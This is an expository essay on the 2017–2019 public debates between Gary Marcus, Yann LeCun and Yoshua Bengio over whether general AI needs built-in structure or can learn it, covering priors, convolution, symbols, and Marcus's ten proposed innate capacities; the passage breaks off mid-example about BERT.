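# Innate Structure or Learning as the Route to General AI: The Marcus, LeCun and Bengio Debates of 2017 to 2019

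## The two debates and the ideas they turned on

Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist, publicly debated Yann LeCun in New York in 2017 and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal in 2019. Both debates were about how much of an intelligent machine its designers must build in and how much it can learn for itself. LeCun and Bengio are computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton. The three later set out their view of the field in a Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*. Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks by adjusting their weights step by step to reduce error. Marcus accepted that it worked well for recognising images and speech, but he disputed whether it could lead, without a good deal of other machinery, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that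 people can.

### New York, Montreal and the quarrel in between

The New York debate took place at New York University on 5 October 2017. NYU's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, directed by the philosophers Ned Block and David Chalmers, hosted it, and Chalmers moderated. Marcus was a professor of psychology at NYU and had founded a machine learning company, Geometric Intelligence. LeCun taught data science at NYU and led AI research at Facebook. The debate was titled *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* Innate machinery here means the algorithms, forms of representation and knowledge that a system has before it learns from experience. Marcus proposed ten pieces of such machinery, and LeCun answered that none of them had to be innate.

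Marcus remembers the evening of the debate as friendly. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, a half-joking piece written after the release of ChatGPT, he recalls that earlier that day he sent LeCun a list of points they agreed on. LeCun quickly accepted the list, and Marcus opened the debate with it.

The friendliness ended after Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* on 2 January 2018, which listed ten problems with deep learning. Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reports the replies on Twitter. Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine learning researcher, posted ten tweets against the paper within a day. LeCun backed him, suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning (learning from examples that people have labelled), and said that the number of Marcus's valuable recommendations was "exactly zero". The Stanford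 AI Lab's *Deep Learning, Structure and Innate Priors* (2018) describes an event a month later, at which LeCun and the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning discussed a question closely related to the one debated in New York.

A second round began in November 2018, after Bengio told an interviewer that deep learning had to be extended to reasoning and causality. Marcus tweeted the interview, welcoming it as a change of view, and LeCun objected. The Next Web's *World-renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* (2018) reproduces a tweet of 26 November in which LeCun granted that something was missing on the way to AGI. He predicted that deep learning, which he defined as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions", would be part of the solution. That definition is broad enough to include many future systems, so the disagreement was partly about what the term meant. The dispute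 continued through 2019, and *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, a contemporary summary, treats the Montreal debate as its climax.

That debate took place on 23 December 2019 at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio directed. Vincent Boucher moderated, and the organiser's page, *The Best Way Forward For AI*, lists the hours as 6:30 to 8:30 in the evening. Each man gave a short presentation, then they talked to each other and took audience questions. Pressenza's advance notice, *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus on the best way forward for AI*, said that both speakers thought the field would gain from hearing where they agreed and disagreed, but it set no specific question. Marcus supplied one a year later, in remarks that appear in Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020), when he asked whether big data and deep learning alone are enough to reach AGI. The two agreed on hybrid systems, which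 combine deep learning with other methods, and, as Smith (2020) noted in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, they differed more over terminology and the history of the various methods. They exchanged written replies until New Year's Day, and Bengio posted a definition of deep learning on 27 December.

### Nativism and empiricism

The NYU centre presented the dispute as a new instance of an old one about the human mind. Nativists hold that important parts of our understanding are innate, while empiricists hold that knowledge comes from experience. Plato argued for nativism with the story of a slave boy who could work out geometry he had never been taught, and John Locke compared the mind before experience to white paper. By the middle of the twentieth century, most scientists thought the empiricists had won. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories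 of Cognition* (2012) traces the revival of nativism to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who pointed out that children master very complicated grammars quickly and with little instruction. If what children hear is not enough for them to learn the grammar by general-purpose learning, they must also rely on something more specific. Philosophers call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

The clearest examples of innate behavior come from animals. Margolis and Laurence's *In Defense of Nativism* describes squirrels that grew up alone, with no solid objects to handle. When they first received nuts, they went through the whole routine of digging and burying, even on a hard floor, where they patted down earth that was not there.

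Nativists and empiricists both accept innate structure but disagree over how many innate systems there are and how specialised they are. Margolis and Laurence, who are nativists, argue that something has to explain why children learn and rocks do not, and that both sides take it to be innate. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that even the behaviourist is "cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". Empiricists propose a few domain-general systems, which work on any subject matter, while nativists add many domain-specific ones, such as systems for language or faces. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) contrasts a highly domain-specific detector, which responds only to flies and controls only the darting of a tongue, with a domain-general memory that can store any experience. Systems can fall anywhere between these extremes, and a person can be a nativist about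 number and an empiricist about cookery.

Marcus put the options into a formula in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a paper that grew partly out of the New York debate:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be almost nothing, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights, and the rest would come from *e*. Marcus attributed roughly this view to Locke and LeCun.

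Buckner thinks this is unfair to empiricists, and he seems to be right about the history. Locke compared the mind at birth to white paper because it had no ideas, but he still gave it faculties such as memory and the power to combine and compare ideas. The formula is still a useful inventory if one does not assume that an empiricist must keep *a* tiny. The centre's labels don't quite fit Marcus either. It described critics like him as wanting "innate domain-specific machinery", but Buckner considers Marcus's list shorter and more domain-general than the one Margolis and Laurence favour, which includes disease, kinship and morality.

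In 2017 hardly anyone in AI used the terms "nativism" and "empiricism". Before the debate, Chalmers told the two speakers that a Google search for "nativism AI" had produced a "did you mean" message. By 2024 a philosophy journal had published Long's *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, which discusses how a dispute about human and animal minds now arises when people build artificial ones.

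### Neural networks, priors and convolution

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a non-linear function *g*:

y = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for *g* turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without a non-linear *g*, any stack of layers could do no more than a single layer can.

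The network learns by gradient descent. Its weights start at random values. For each example, it produces an output, and a formula called the loss, *L*, measures how far that output is from the right answer. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is the rate at which *L* would change if that weight rose slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η(∂L/∂w), where η sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a network has one weight and no *g*, so its output is *w* times the input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and *w* is 1, then the output is 2 and the squared-error loss is 16. The slope is −16, so with η at 0.05 the weight rises to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Deep learning repeats this for millions or billions of weights over very many examples, and the network ends up following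 a rule that nobody wrote into it.

People choose how a network's units are arranged, and this is one way to build a prior into the network. A prior, or inductive bias, is an assumption built into a learning system that makes it favour some generalisations over others. The standard example is convolution, which LeCun developed for neural networks in the late 1980s.

Suppose a layer takes in a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels and gives out another grid of 32 by 32 numbers. Each grid has 1,024 entries. If every pixel feeds every output unit, the layer has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights to learn. Now let each output unit look only at the 3 by 3 patch of pixels around its own position. That leaves nine weights for each unit, or at most 9,216 in all. Finally, make every unit use the same nine weights. The layer has become a single small filter that slides across the image, and it has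 9 weights. (A working network uses many such filters in each layer, one perhaps responding to vertical edges and another to corners, but the saving is still enormous.)

Those two cuts correspond to two assumptions about images. Looking only at a small patch assumes that neighbouring pixels are informative about one another, so that a layer can detect local patterns and leave larger ones to later layers. Sharing the weights assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. If a cat moves from the left of a picture to the right, the filter's response moves with it, so the network does not have to learn to recognise cats separately in each position. Neither assumption is specific to cats, but both would be bad ones for, say, a spreadsheet in which the order of the columns means nothing.

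Marcus calls convolution the prior that made deep learning work, and he often points out that in 1989 LeCun justified it by the need to build some knowledge of the task into the system. Researchers disagree about whether it counts as "innate knowledge". Goel, a computer scientist who edited *AI Magazine*, complains that one camp sees no prior knowledge in an image network, while the other sees plenty in the design of its layers. He thinks such arguments produce "much heat but little insight".

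### Why the question is how much structure, and of what kind

In 1996 David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorem, which rules out a learner with no assumptions. Averaged over every possible problem, no learning method does better than any other on cases it has not seen.

Suppose a system must learn which settings of three switches turn on a lamp, and it has seen the outcome for six of the eight settings. Four different rules fit everything it has seen, because each of the two remaining settings might or might not light the lamp. If all four rules are equally likely, any method of guessing, including tossing a coin, will get one of the two unseen settings right on average. To do better, the learner must favour some rules over others before seeing the evidence, for instance by preferring rules that ignore one of the switches. That preference is a prior, and it helps only if it matches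 reality. For example, DeepMind, Google's AI company, gave its Go program the knowledge that a rotated or mirrored board is equivalent to the original, but left this out for chess, where it is false.

Marcus concluded that *a* in his formula can never be zero, and he cited a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues for the same point about *r*. He was right that some structure is necessary, so the real question is how much. The theorem doesn't favor a list of ten innate items over a list of two, because it gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including vast numbers in which the past is no guide to anything. The actual world is far more orderly, and a few weak assumptions might be enough to learn a great deal about it.

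"Of what kind" is also ambiguous, as later arguments about language models, networks that learn to predict text, show. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that these models are not blank slates, since networks with different designs can learn from the same data and generalise differently, though the usual designs contain nothing specific to language. The linguists Rawski and Heinz object that biases particular to an architecture are, in a sense, already domain-specific. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies that cognitive scientists use "domain-specific" differently. They call a learner domain-general if its biases do not confine it to one subject, and the biases of language models do not confine them to language. This usage seems more useful, since under the other almost any learner would count as domain-specific. It also allows the answer to differ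 between machines and people. According to *The New Associationism* (2026), the success of a general learning mechanism in AI does not show that human learners do without domain-specific biases, and how much structure people and animals bring to learning remains open.

### Symbols

The Montreal debate added a question about the form of the machinery. In classical AI, which dominated the field before neural networks, a symbol is a token that stands for something and that a program handles according to explicit rules. Marcus explains the idea with algebra in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), an essay in *Nautilus* magazine. In x = y + 2, the letters are variables. Assigning the value 5 to y is binding, and adding 2 to get 7 is an operation. The operation works for every value of y, including values nobody has tried. Logic works the same way. If plonk implies queegle, and queegle is false,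 then plonk is false, whatever the two words mean.

Symbol manipulation is computing with variables, instances, bindings between the two, and operations that apply to every value of a variable. Virtually all ordinary software does it. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, proposed that a system of this kind has what is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, a claim they called the physical symbol system hypothesis. A neural network represents things as patterns of numbers spread over many units, and it has no obvious counterpart to a variable. Much of the disagreement between Marcus and Bengio was about whether such patterns can come to function as variables.

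Whether machinery is innate is a separate question from whether it is symbolic, though the debaters often conflated the two. Convolution, for example, is innate but involves no symbols in this sense. A pupil who learns algebra acquires symbolic rules from a teacher, though learning them may draw on inborn capacities.

### What AI could do in 2017 and 2019

When Marcus and LeCun met, the most celebrated results were in games. DeepMind had built a system that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score, and its AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of Go. Later in October 2017 came AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed AlphaGo without training on human games, and in December AlphaZero, which extended the approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Another program, DeepStack, had succeeded at poker. These achievements were narrow. AlphaZero had the rules and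 the board built in, and Marcus noted that it might need retraining from scratch for a board of a different size, whereas a person would just start playing.

Deep learning had also transformed image and speech recognition, but François Chollet, a Google engineer whom Marcus quoted, thought progress on such problems had reached diminishing returns by 2016–17. In a 2018 study, image recognisers often misidentified familiar objects rotated into unusual positions, and one network mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplow.

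By the time of the Montreal debate, attention had begun to shift to language. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could continue almost any opening sentence with fluent prose. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) granted that the results could look like understanding, but showed that GPT-2 failed simple tests. Told that someone had dropped clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, and asked where the clothes were, it answered "at my mom's house". Told that there were six frogs on a log, that two left and three joined, it said there were seventeen. Both answers were of the right kind, a place and a number, but wrong. Marcus thought that larger training sets and better architectures would help somewhat but that the problem needed a more fundamental rethink. Three months after the debate, MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology's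 future* (2020) similarly still described AI as narrow, fragile and unable to adapt to changing environments.

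## Marcus's case for building in more structure

Marcus saw GPT-2's seventeen frogs as a late example of a weakness he had been describing since the 1990s. He thought that a system that starts with almost nothing and learns everything from examples would do well on cases close to those examples and badly on others, and that more examples would not fix this. He wanted to build more structure into the system from the start. He argued for this at NYU in October 2017 and then in two papers, one about what deep learning lacked and one about what should be innate.

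### The formula and the list of ten

By "innate" Marcus means acquired independently of learning, one of more than two dozen senses that scientists have given the word. His formula, cognition = f(a, r, k, e), can be applied to a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. The network's rule for adjusting weights is an innate algorithm, *a*. Its input grid of pixels and its ten output units, which stand for the digits 0 to 9, are formats of representation, *r*. If its designers built in no knowledge of digits, the innate knowledge, *k*, is zero. The labelled examples are the experience, *e*. Even this network is not a blank slate, because a blank slate would have no *r*.

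In every working system, designers decide in advance how many layers a network has, what its inputs and outputs represent and how fast its weights change. Marcus accepts these choices but complains that researchers make them to get a system running and rarely ask, as a psychologist would, which of them a developing mind might need.

One weakness of the formula is that nobody has specified *f*. Marcus's argument relies on the idea that a system with more *k* can manage with less *e*, but a designer cannot use the formula to work out whether a built-in notion of causality would replace a thousand examples or a trillion.

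At NYU Marcus named ten things that he thought AI would need to have built in.

| Candidate | An example of what it allows |
|---|---|
| Representations of objects | Treating a cup as one thing, separate from the table under it |
| Structured, algebraic representations | Keeping track of who chased whom in "the dog that chased the cat ran off" |
| Operations over variables | Adding 2 to any number, including one never met before |
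| A type–token distinction | Telling one particular bicycle from bicycles in general, even if another looks identical |
| A capacity to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and enduring individuals | Finding a way round a sofa to a ball, and taking it for the same ball that rolled there |
| A way of representing the affordances of objects (what one can do with them) | Seeing that a chair will do to stand on |
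| Spatiotemporal contiguity | Expecting a ball to pass through the space between two points, not to jump |
| Causality | Knowing that rain wets the street but that hosing the street will not bring rain |
| Translational invariance | Recognising a letter wherever it falls on the page |
| A capacity for cost-benefit analysis | Deciding whether a short cut is worth a steep climb |

Marcus made the list by combining two older ones. From *The Algebraic Mind*, his 2001 book about how minds store and manipulate information, he took structured representations, operations over variables and the distinction between types (kinds of things) and tokens (individual members of a kind). The second list came from Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist who argues that infants have "core knowledge" of a few domains. The items on objects, places and continuous motion match Spelke's work, though *The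 Algebraic Mind* also discusses individuals that persist over time. Marcus did not assign every item to a source, and some are hard to place. One of these is translational invariance, which convolution already built into LeCun's own networks.

Looking back, Marcus thought the list was too short. He called the absence of time a "glaring omission", and said that perhaps he should have included the ability to infer other people's intentions. This second gap is surprising given where the list came from. Spelke described six core systems to him in an email, and two of them are about other people: one covers agents and their goals, the other social beings and how they engage with one another. (The other four cover objects, number and two kinds of geometry.)

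Marcus does not claim to know how long the list should be. His former teacher Steven Pinker proposed a much longer one for human beings, with entries for contamination, kinship, justice and mating, though Marcus presumes that a machine can do without the entry for mating. Spelke gave a reason to keep the list short: the more separate systems an infant has, the harder it is to work out which one to use. Marcus also does not want to build in everything people can do. He suggests, for example, that people probably learn to think ahead in a board game by combining a sense of time, causality, other people's intentions, and costs and benefits.

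### Variables, instances, bindings and operations

The items from *The Algebraic Mind* amount to symbol manipulation, which Marcus has defended longer than anything else on the list. In *The Next Decade in AI*, he uses the equation y = x + 2 to illustrate the four parts of symbol manipulation. Here x and y are variables, a number such as 3 is an instance, setting x to 3 is a binding, and adding 2 is an operation, which works for any value of x.

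Programmers depend on this. One of Marcus's examples is the circular shift, an instruction that moves every digit of a binary number along by one place and wraps the end digit around to the other side. A chip's designers define what happens at each position, so the instruction works from its first use, without any learning from experience.

Machine learning usually works the other way round, by estimating a rule from samples, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl has likened to curve fitting. Suppose a learner sees three cases: 1 gives 3, 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 5. The rule y = x + 2 fits them, but so does

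y = x + 2 + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

because the extra term is zero in all three cases. When x is 10, the first rule gives 12 and the second gives 516. The samples alone cannot tell the learner which is right, and nothing warns its user that the answers have gone wrong. Marcus cites a system that added up rows of ones correctly as far as six of them and failed from seven onwards. No programmer would accept a loop that ran properly only for counts below seven. His own experiments in the 1990s, in which small networks learned to copy even numbers but not odd ones, had persuaded him that the problem was general.

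The advantage is real, but it is narrower than Marcus sometimes makes it sound. A symbolic rule applies to every value, but it may be the wrong rule. A program that computes y = x + 3 when it should add 2 gets every answer wrong. And a very simple curve fitter, one that considers only straight lines, will recover y = x + 2 from two of the cases above and extend it correctly to a million, because someone made the right assumption about the form of the answer. The difficult part is finding the rule, and symbols alone don't help with that.

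Marcus agrees that operations over variables explain nothing about learning, and this is his main reason for wanting hybrids, in which deep learning extracts patterns from large amounts of data and symbols represent abstractions. He does not want to return to the expert systems of the 1980s, which relied almost entirely on handwritten rules. He also does not insist that the symbols be separate from the network. In Nautilus he explains that a secondary aim of *The Algebraic Mind* was to show how one could build variables and operations from neuron-like parts.

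### The ten problems with deep learning, and the replies

*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* makes the negative half of Marcus's case by raising ten concerns about deep learning. These overlap a good deal and fall into three groups.

Four of the problems are about learning and generalising. Deep learning needs a great deal of data, its solutions transfer poorly, it works best when the world stays the same, and it is easy to fool. Marcus illustrates the first with an invented word. If a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, a person can say at once whether any of their friends has one, whereas the deep learning of the day had no way to learn from a definition. On transfer, he cites a test by the company Vicarious of an Atari-playing system on slightly altered versions of Breakout, a game in which the player breaks through a wall with a ball. The system failed when the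 team changed the height of the paddle. Observers had credited an earlier system with discovering how to tunnel through the wall, but Marcus doubted that such systems had any concept of a wall. His example of a changing world is Google Flu Trends, which predicted epidemics well from people's searches and then missed the peak of the 2013 season. Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed how easily models are fooled by adding one irrelevant sentence to passages in a reading test, which cut the average accuracy of sixteen models from 75% to 36%.

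Another four of Marcus's criticisms concern what a network can represent. He argued that deep learning had no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a clause. It struggled with inferences that go beyond the text, which depend on noticing differences such as that between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary". It also made little use of what people already know. For example, researchers trained a network to predict from pixels whether towers of blocks would fall, without giving it any physics. Finally, it did not distinguish causes from correlations. Children's height and vocabulary increase together, for example, but growing taller does not cause children to learn words.

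The remaining two complaints are about engineering. It is hard to tell why a network with millions of weights gave a particular answer, which matters in medicine or finance. It is also hard to build large, dependable systems from parts that come without guarantees, and for this reason a team at Google had compared machine learning to a high-interest credit card.

Marcus traced many of these problems to networks doing well near their training examples but breaking down further away. He gave this problem, "more than any other", as the reason to look beyond deep learning. He suggested four directions: unsupervised learning, especially the kind children do when they set themselves problems; hybrids of deep learning and symbolic systems; ideas from cognitive and developmental psychology; and harder tests, such as answering open-ended questions about any video.

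In the paper, Marcus argues against abandoning deep learning, comparing it to a power screwdriver that needs other tools beside it. Some readers nevertheless took the paper as a call to give up on deep learning. The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works* (2018) said that Marcus wanted the field to abandon it and start over. The misreading was partly understandable, because Marcus had tweeted the previous September that "we need to start over".

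Dietterich's reply was more substantial. As Synced reported, he objected that deep learning acquires representations as well as mappings from inputs to outputs. A translation network reads a sentence, represents it in memory and then produces a sentence in another language, and it did this better than anything in classical AI. The example was a good one because translation requires some handling of clauses within clauses. Marcus's paper mentions translation only in passing and doesn't explain how systems that supposedly had no natural way to deal with hierarchy did it so well. Dietterich also described deep learning as a new style of programming, "differentiable programming", whose reusable parts, such as convolution and memory units, researchers were still discovering. On that view, the ten problems corresponded to parts that had not yet been found.

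LeCun's charge that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning is not quite fair. In the paper, Marcus says that deep learning and unsupervised learning are compatible, and he describes LeCun's proposal to train networks by having them predict the next frame of a video. But Marcus expected too little from this approach. He wrote that such systems would still need masses of data and lack explicit variables, and that he saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". Large language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text, have since made much of that judgement out of date. They still need masses of data, but a chatbot can now apply the definition of a schmister to any family described to it.

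Nine of the paper's ten headings contain the words "thus far", so Marcus was describing the systems of 2017, not claiming to have proved a limit. When Dietterich later pointed out that there was no such proof, Marcus agreed but said the evidence was still strongly suggestive. The paper was still discussed after the field had moved on. *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which is organised around Marcus's paper, warned that sudden success might have "intoxicated the research community".

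### Does the argument show that structure must be innate?

Marcus begins his positive case with the claim that innateness enables learning, and he thinks people are wrong to treat the two as rivals. Chomsky's proposed language acquisition device, for instance, is an innate mechanism for learning. Marcus argues that the more a learner knows at the outset, the fewer possibilities it has to search and the easier the rest becomes. Spelke makes the related point that children could hardly learn how objects behave if they could not first pick objects out.

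The three switches and the lamp show how much built-in structure can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. The switches have eight settings, and the lamp may be on or off in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner that allows for all of them must see all eight settings to be sure of the right one. If the learner is instead built to assume that one switch controls the lamp, either directly or in reverse, only six rules are left, and three well-chosen settings will identify the right one. But if the lamp needs two switches on at once, this learner will never find the rule, however many settings it sees.

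Few people on either side would dispute that good starting knowledge helps and bad starting knowledge can do lasting harm. This does not show that the knowledge must be innate, because knowledge that a system learned earlier narrows the search just as well. Marcus warned that relearning everything would force each AI system to repeat much of a billion years of evolution. Engineers can avoid this repetition by training one network and copying its weights into others, which is impossible with animals. Only the first network then has to learn from scratch.

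Marcus says one of the weakest objections he has heard is a similar one, that evolution is itself a form of learning on a longer timescale. He replies that this stretches "learning" to cover everything Locke, Plato and Chomsky ever proposed. By that definition, rock formations could also be said to have learned their shape. Marcus sees evolution as a way of producing machinery that contains prior knowledge, so he doesn't consider it an alternative to prior knowledge.

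He is right about the word, and relabelling innate structure as learned does not mean that infants start with any less of it. A better version of the objection concerns where structure comes from. Evolution produced whatever is innate in us without a designer who understood it. If a blind search can do that, then perhaps a long training run can produce the structure that Marcus wants people to write in. He doesn't rule this out. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Gary Marcus*, he says that evolution is not logically necessary for building intelligence, because a good engineer might do the same work, and that artificial evolution has gone slowly because researchers start it with almost nothing. The question is then whether it takes fewer resources to design the structure or to search for it.

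Designing innate structure takes a lot of work, as Marcus knows from experience. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, with a colleague, tried to state in logic what a person understands about containers. Marcus says the paper was about 45 pages long and that Davis spent about three months getting the logical statements right. Cyc, a project to encode common sense by hand that began in 1984, has taken thousands of person-years, and Marcus concedes that the results have not been compelling. In Montreal, Bengio was willing to build in convolution because it takes only "three lines of code", but he worried about priors that would need much more. Marcus answered that more than 90% of our genome is expressed in the development of the brain, and that computers have even more room than genomes do. Even with enough room, someone still has to find the right priors and state them correctly, which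 is the main difficulty.

Marcus's favourite evidence against LeCun is LeCun's own 1989 paper on convolution. It reported that a network with convolution built in recognised digits more accurately than a simpler one without it, and concluded that "generalization goes up ... as the amount of built-in knowledge goes up". This shows that LeCun once held that built-in knowledge helps, and that in this instance it did. It is weaker evidence about how much a system needs today, because built-in knowledge helps most when examples are scarce, and the networks of 1989 had very few by modern standards. LeCun could accept everything in the paper and still think that, with enough data, the best amount of built-in knowledge is small.

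Marcus considered his negative argument, that DeepMind had removed less human knowledge from its Go programs than it advertised, indisputable. He called his positive argument, that adding the right knowledge makes systems better, the weaker of the two. It rested on a few cases, and he knew of no systematic search for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many problems. He wrote that whether AGI needs machinery like that on his list was "an open empirical question".

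Two years later Marcus was more confident. In *The Next Decade in AI* he strongly suspected that serious progress required starting with frameworks for time, space and causality. His reason was that the largest companies had given almost limitless resources to systems with almost no built-in structure and still could not get them to reason reliably. This was a fair description of AI in 2020, but the argument holds only as long as no such system succeeds.

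### From human minds to machines

Much of Marcus's evidence is about people and animals. He cites experiments with infants and biological findings that genes direct the assembly of a rough first draft of the brain. The brain's basic structure, he notes, is present at birth even when nerve cells cannot pass signals to each other. But if humans are born with everything on the list, it still would not follow that a machine needs any of it.

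Marcus accepts this. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that what biology gives its creatures and what AI should have are separate questions, and that the answers don't have to be the same. The *Critical Appraisal* likewise calls the mind "deeply error prone" and treats it as a source of hypotheses for engineers rather than something to copy.

He also gives a reason why the two answers might differ. Animals may be born with abilities that they could in principle have learned, because learning them is dangerous. A baby ibex can climb down a mountain a few hours after birth, and one that had to learn by trial and error would fall. But a robot can make its mistakes in a simulator. So the fact that an ability is innate in animals is poor evidence that it can't be learned.

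Another of his arguments works against him here. Marcus tells people who say that brains do not use symbols that it would not matter if they were right, because humans have no chips for floating-point arithmetic either, and nobody thinks AI should do without them. That is a good reply, but it implies that AI need not match the brain, in which case AI may not need everything that brains use.

The human brain shows that intelligence is possible with limited resources. It runs on about 20 watts, and a child can learn a new word from very few examples. What a child is born with is therefore an obvious place to look for ideas when building a machine that must learn from equally little, such as a household robot that has to learn to use an unfamiliar kettle in one or two tries. It is a much less obvious guide for a system that can read much of what people have written. In either case, the way to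 find out whether an item belongs on the list is to build the system with it and without it. Hardly anyone was making that comparison across a broad range of problems in 2018, as Marcus complained.

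## LeCun's case that structure should be learned

At NYU, Chalmers asked LeCun about the ten items on Marcus's list. LeCun answered that an AI system needed none of them to be innate, and he suggested no others. The written account comes from LeCun's opponent, Marcus, in the 2018 paper on innateness.

Marcus later stated the claim more broadly in *Open letter responding to Yann LeCun*, where he recalls LeCun arguing that AI needed no innate structure at all. He finds this hard to reconcile with LeCun's later design, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which has a critic and separate modules for perception, memory and action before it has any experience. But LeCun (2017) had already presented a similar design in *A Path to AI*, nine months before the debate. Its agent had parts for perception, prediction, planning and working memory. It also had an objective, a measure of the agent's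 "happiness", that was partly "hardwired and immutable".

LeCun rejected building in knowledge of what the world contains, such as objects that persist or causes that have effects, but he probably did not mean at NYU that a machine could start with nothing. The announcement from the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness attributed a similarly moderate position to him, that general mechanisms for learning from the environment would "play the most important role".

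### Structure as a necessary evil

LeCun explained his attitude to structure more fully in the discussion with Christopher Manning at Stanford in February 2018. See (2018), who moderated it, reports that LeCun called structure a "necessary evil" and Manning called it a "necessary good". LeCun objected that every piece of structure is an assumption that is wrong for some of the data. Convolution, for example, treats all positions in an image alike, which discards useful information in passport photographs, where the eyes are always at about the same height. LeCun guessed that even convolutional networks, his own invention, might be obsolete in ten years.

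LeCun also made the stronger claim that convolution and similar devices are only a "meta-level substrate" that makes training work. He said a similar network without them would do just as well but take longer to train.

Part of LeCun's claim is certainly true. The layer with 1,048,576 weights can do everything the small sliding filter with nine weights does, if nearly all of each output unit's weights are zero and the rest match the filter's nine values. Training could arrive at that arrangement. But the large layer needs more examples as well as more time, because it must learn about each position separately. If the cats in the training images are always on the left, the layer won't learn to recognize cats on the right, however long it trains. LeCun's claim is therefore plausible when data is almost unlimited, but doubtful when data is scarce.

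LeCun cited the brain as evidence. He said it has no innate convolution, yet it learns to detect edges at various angles, as the first layer of a convolutional network does. Convolution assumes that nearby points belong together and that the same patterns turn up everywhere, and his argument is stronger against building in the second assumption than the first. In his lectures, LeCun credited the idea of convolution to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found that a neuron in the visual cortex connects to a small neighbourhood of the visual field. If that wiring is innate, the brain starts with the first assumption and has to learn only the second.

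Even the assumption about nearby points may be learnable. In *How Can Machines Learn as Efficiently as Animals and Humans*, a lecture at Brown University in late November 2017, LeCun was asked what would happen if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way. He said that a convolutional network would have a very hard time, but that researchers had shown how to recover the original layout by working out which pixels vary together. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so the regularity that convolution builds in can be found in the data.

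Manning thought that the right structure lets a system learn more from less data, and at a higher level of abstraction. He argued that networks for language should be recursive because language itself is recursive, since a clause can contain another clause. He accepted that networks that combined words in the order given by a sentence's grammatical tree had produced mixed results. He also discussed *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, in which a network with no built-in trees learned to parse sentences, or work out their grammatical structure. That result favours LeCun, because parsing is the task on which built-in recursion ought to help most.

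Manning also argued that researchers with enough data and computing power had little reason to build systems that learned concepts efficiently. They could succeed with "glorified nearest neighbor learning", in which a system handles a new case by its superficial resemblance to old ones. He thought this had "perverted the field" of computational linguistics. See tried to get LeCun to respond but could not tell what he thought of the argument.

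LeCun and Manning agreed that machines had to learn with far less supervision, as children do when they sort objects into kinds without anyone naming them. Manning thought built-in structure would make this possible. He wanted designers to supply "primitives and scaffolding", though not to return to hand-built grammars. LeCun thought that a machine able to learn without supervision would find the structure for itself, so building the scaffolding would be wasted effort.

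See describes this as perhaps a chicken-and-egg distinction, which is partly right. People design the attention mechanism, for example, but the network learns how to use it to work out which words in each sentence bear on which others. Neither "built in" nor "learned" describes attention well, and LeCun and Manning disagreed about which term described the layered hierarchy of a convolutional network. Their recommendations still differed, since Manning's would lead researchers to look for better architectures, and LeCun's to look for better things to predict.

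### Predicting everything from everything

LeCun proposed a training method as an alternative to built-in knowledge. *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI* (LeCun and Vodrahalli, 2017), Kiran Vodrahalli's notes on a lecture of 20 November 2017, describes the method as "predicting everything from everything else". The machine treats part of its input as hidden, predicts that part from the rest, and checks its prediction. LeCun then called this predictive or unsupervised learning, and later preferred the name self-supervised learning. It uses the same algorithms as supervised learning, but the right answers come from the data instead of human labellers.

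The method is easiest to follow with text. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* episode, recorded in 2019, LeCun describes systems like Google's BERT, which take in a window of about a dozen words with 15% of them removed. For example, the training program might blank out "water" and "table" in "The jug tipped over and the water ran across the kitchen table".

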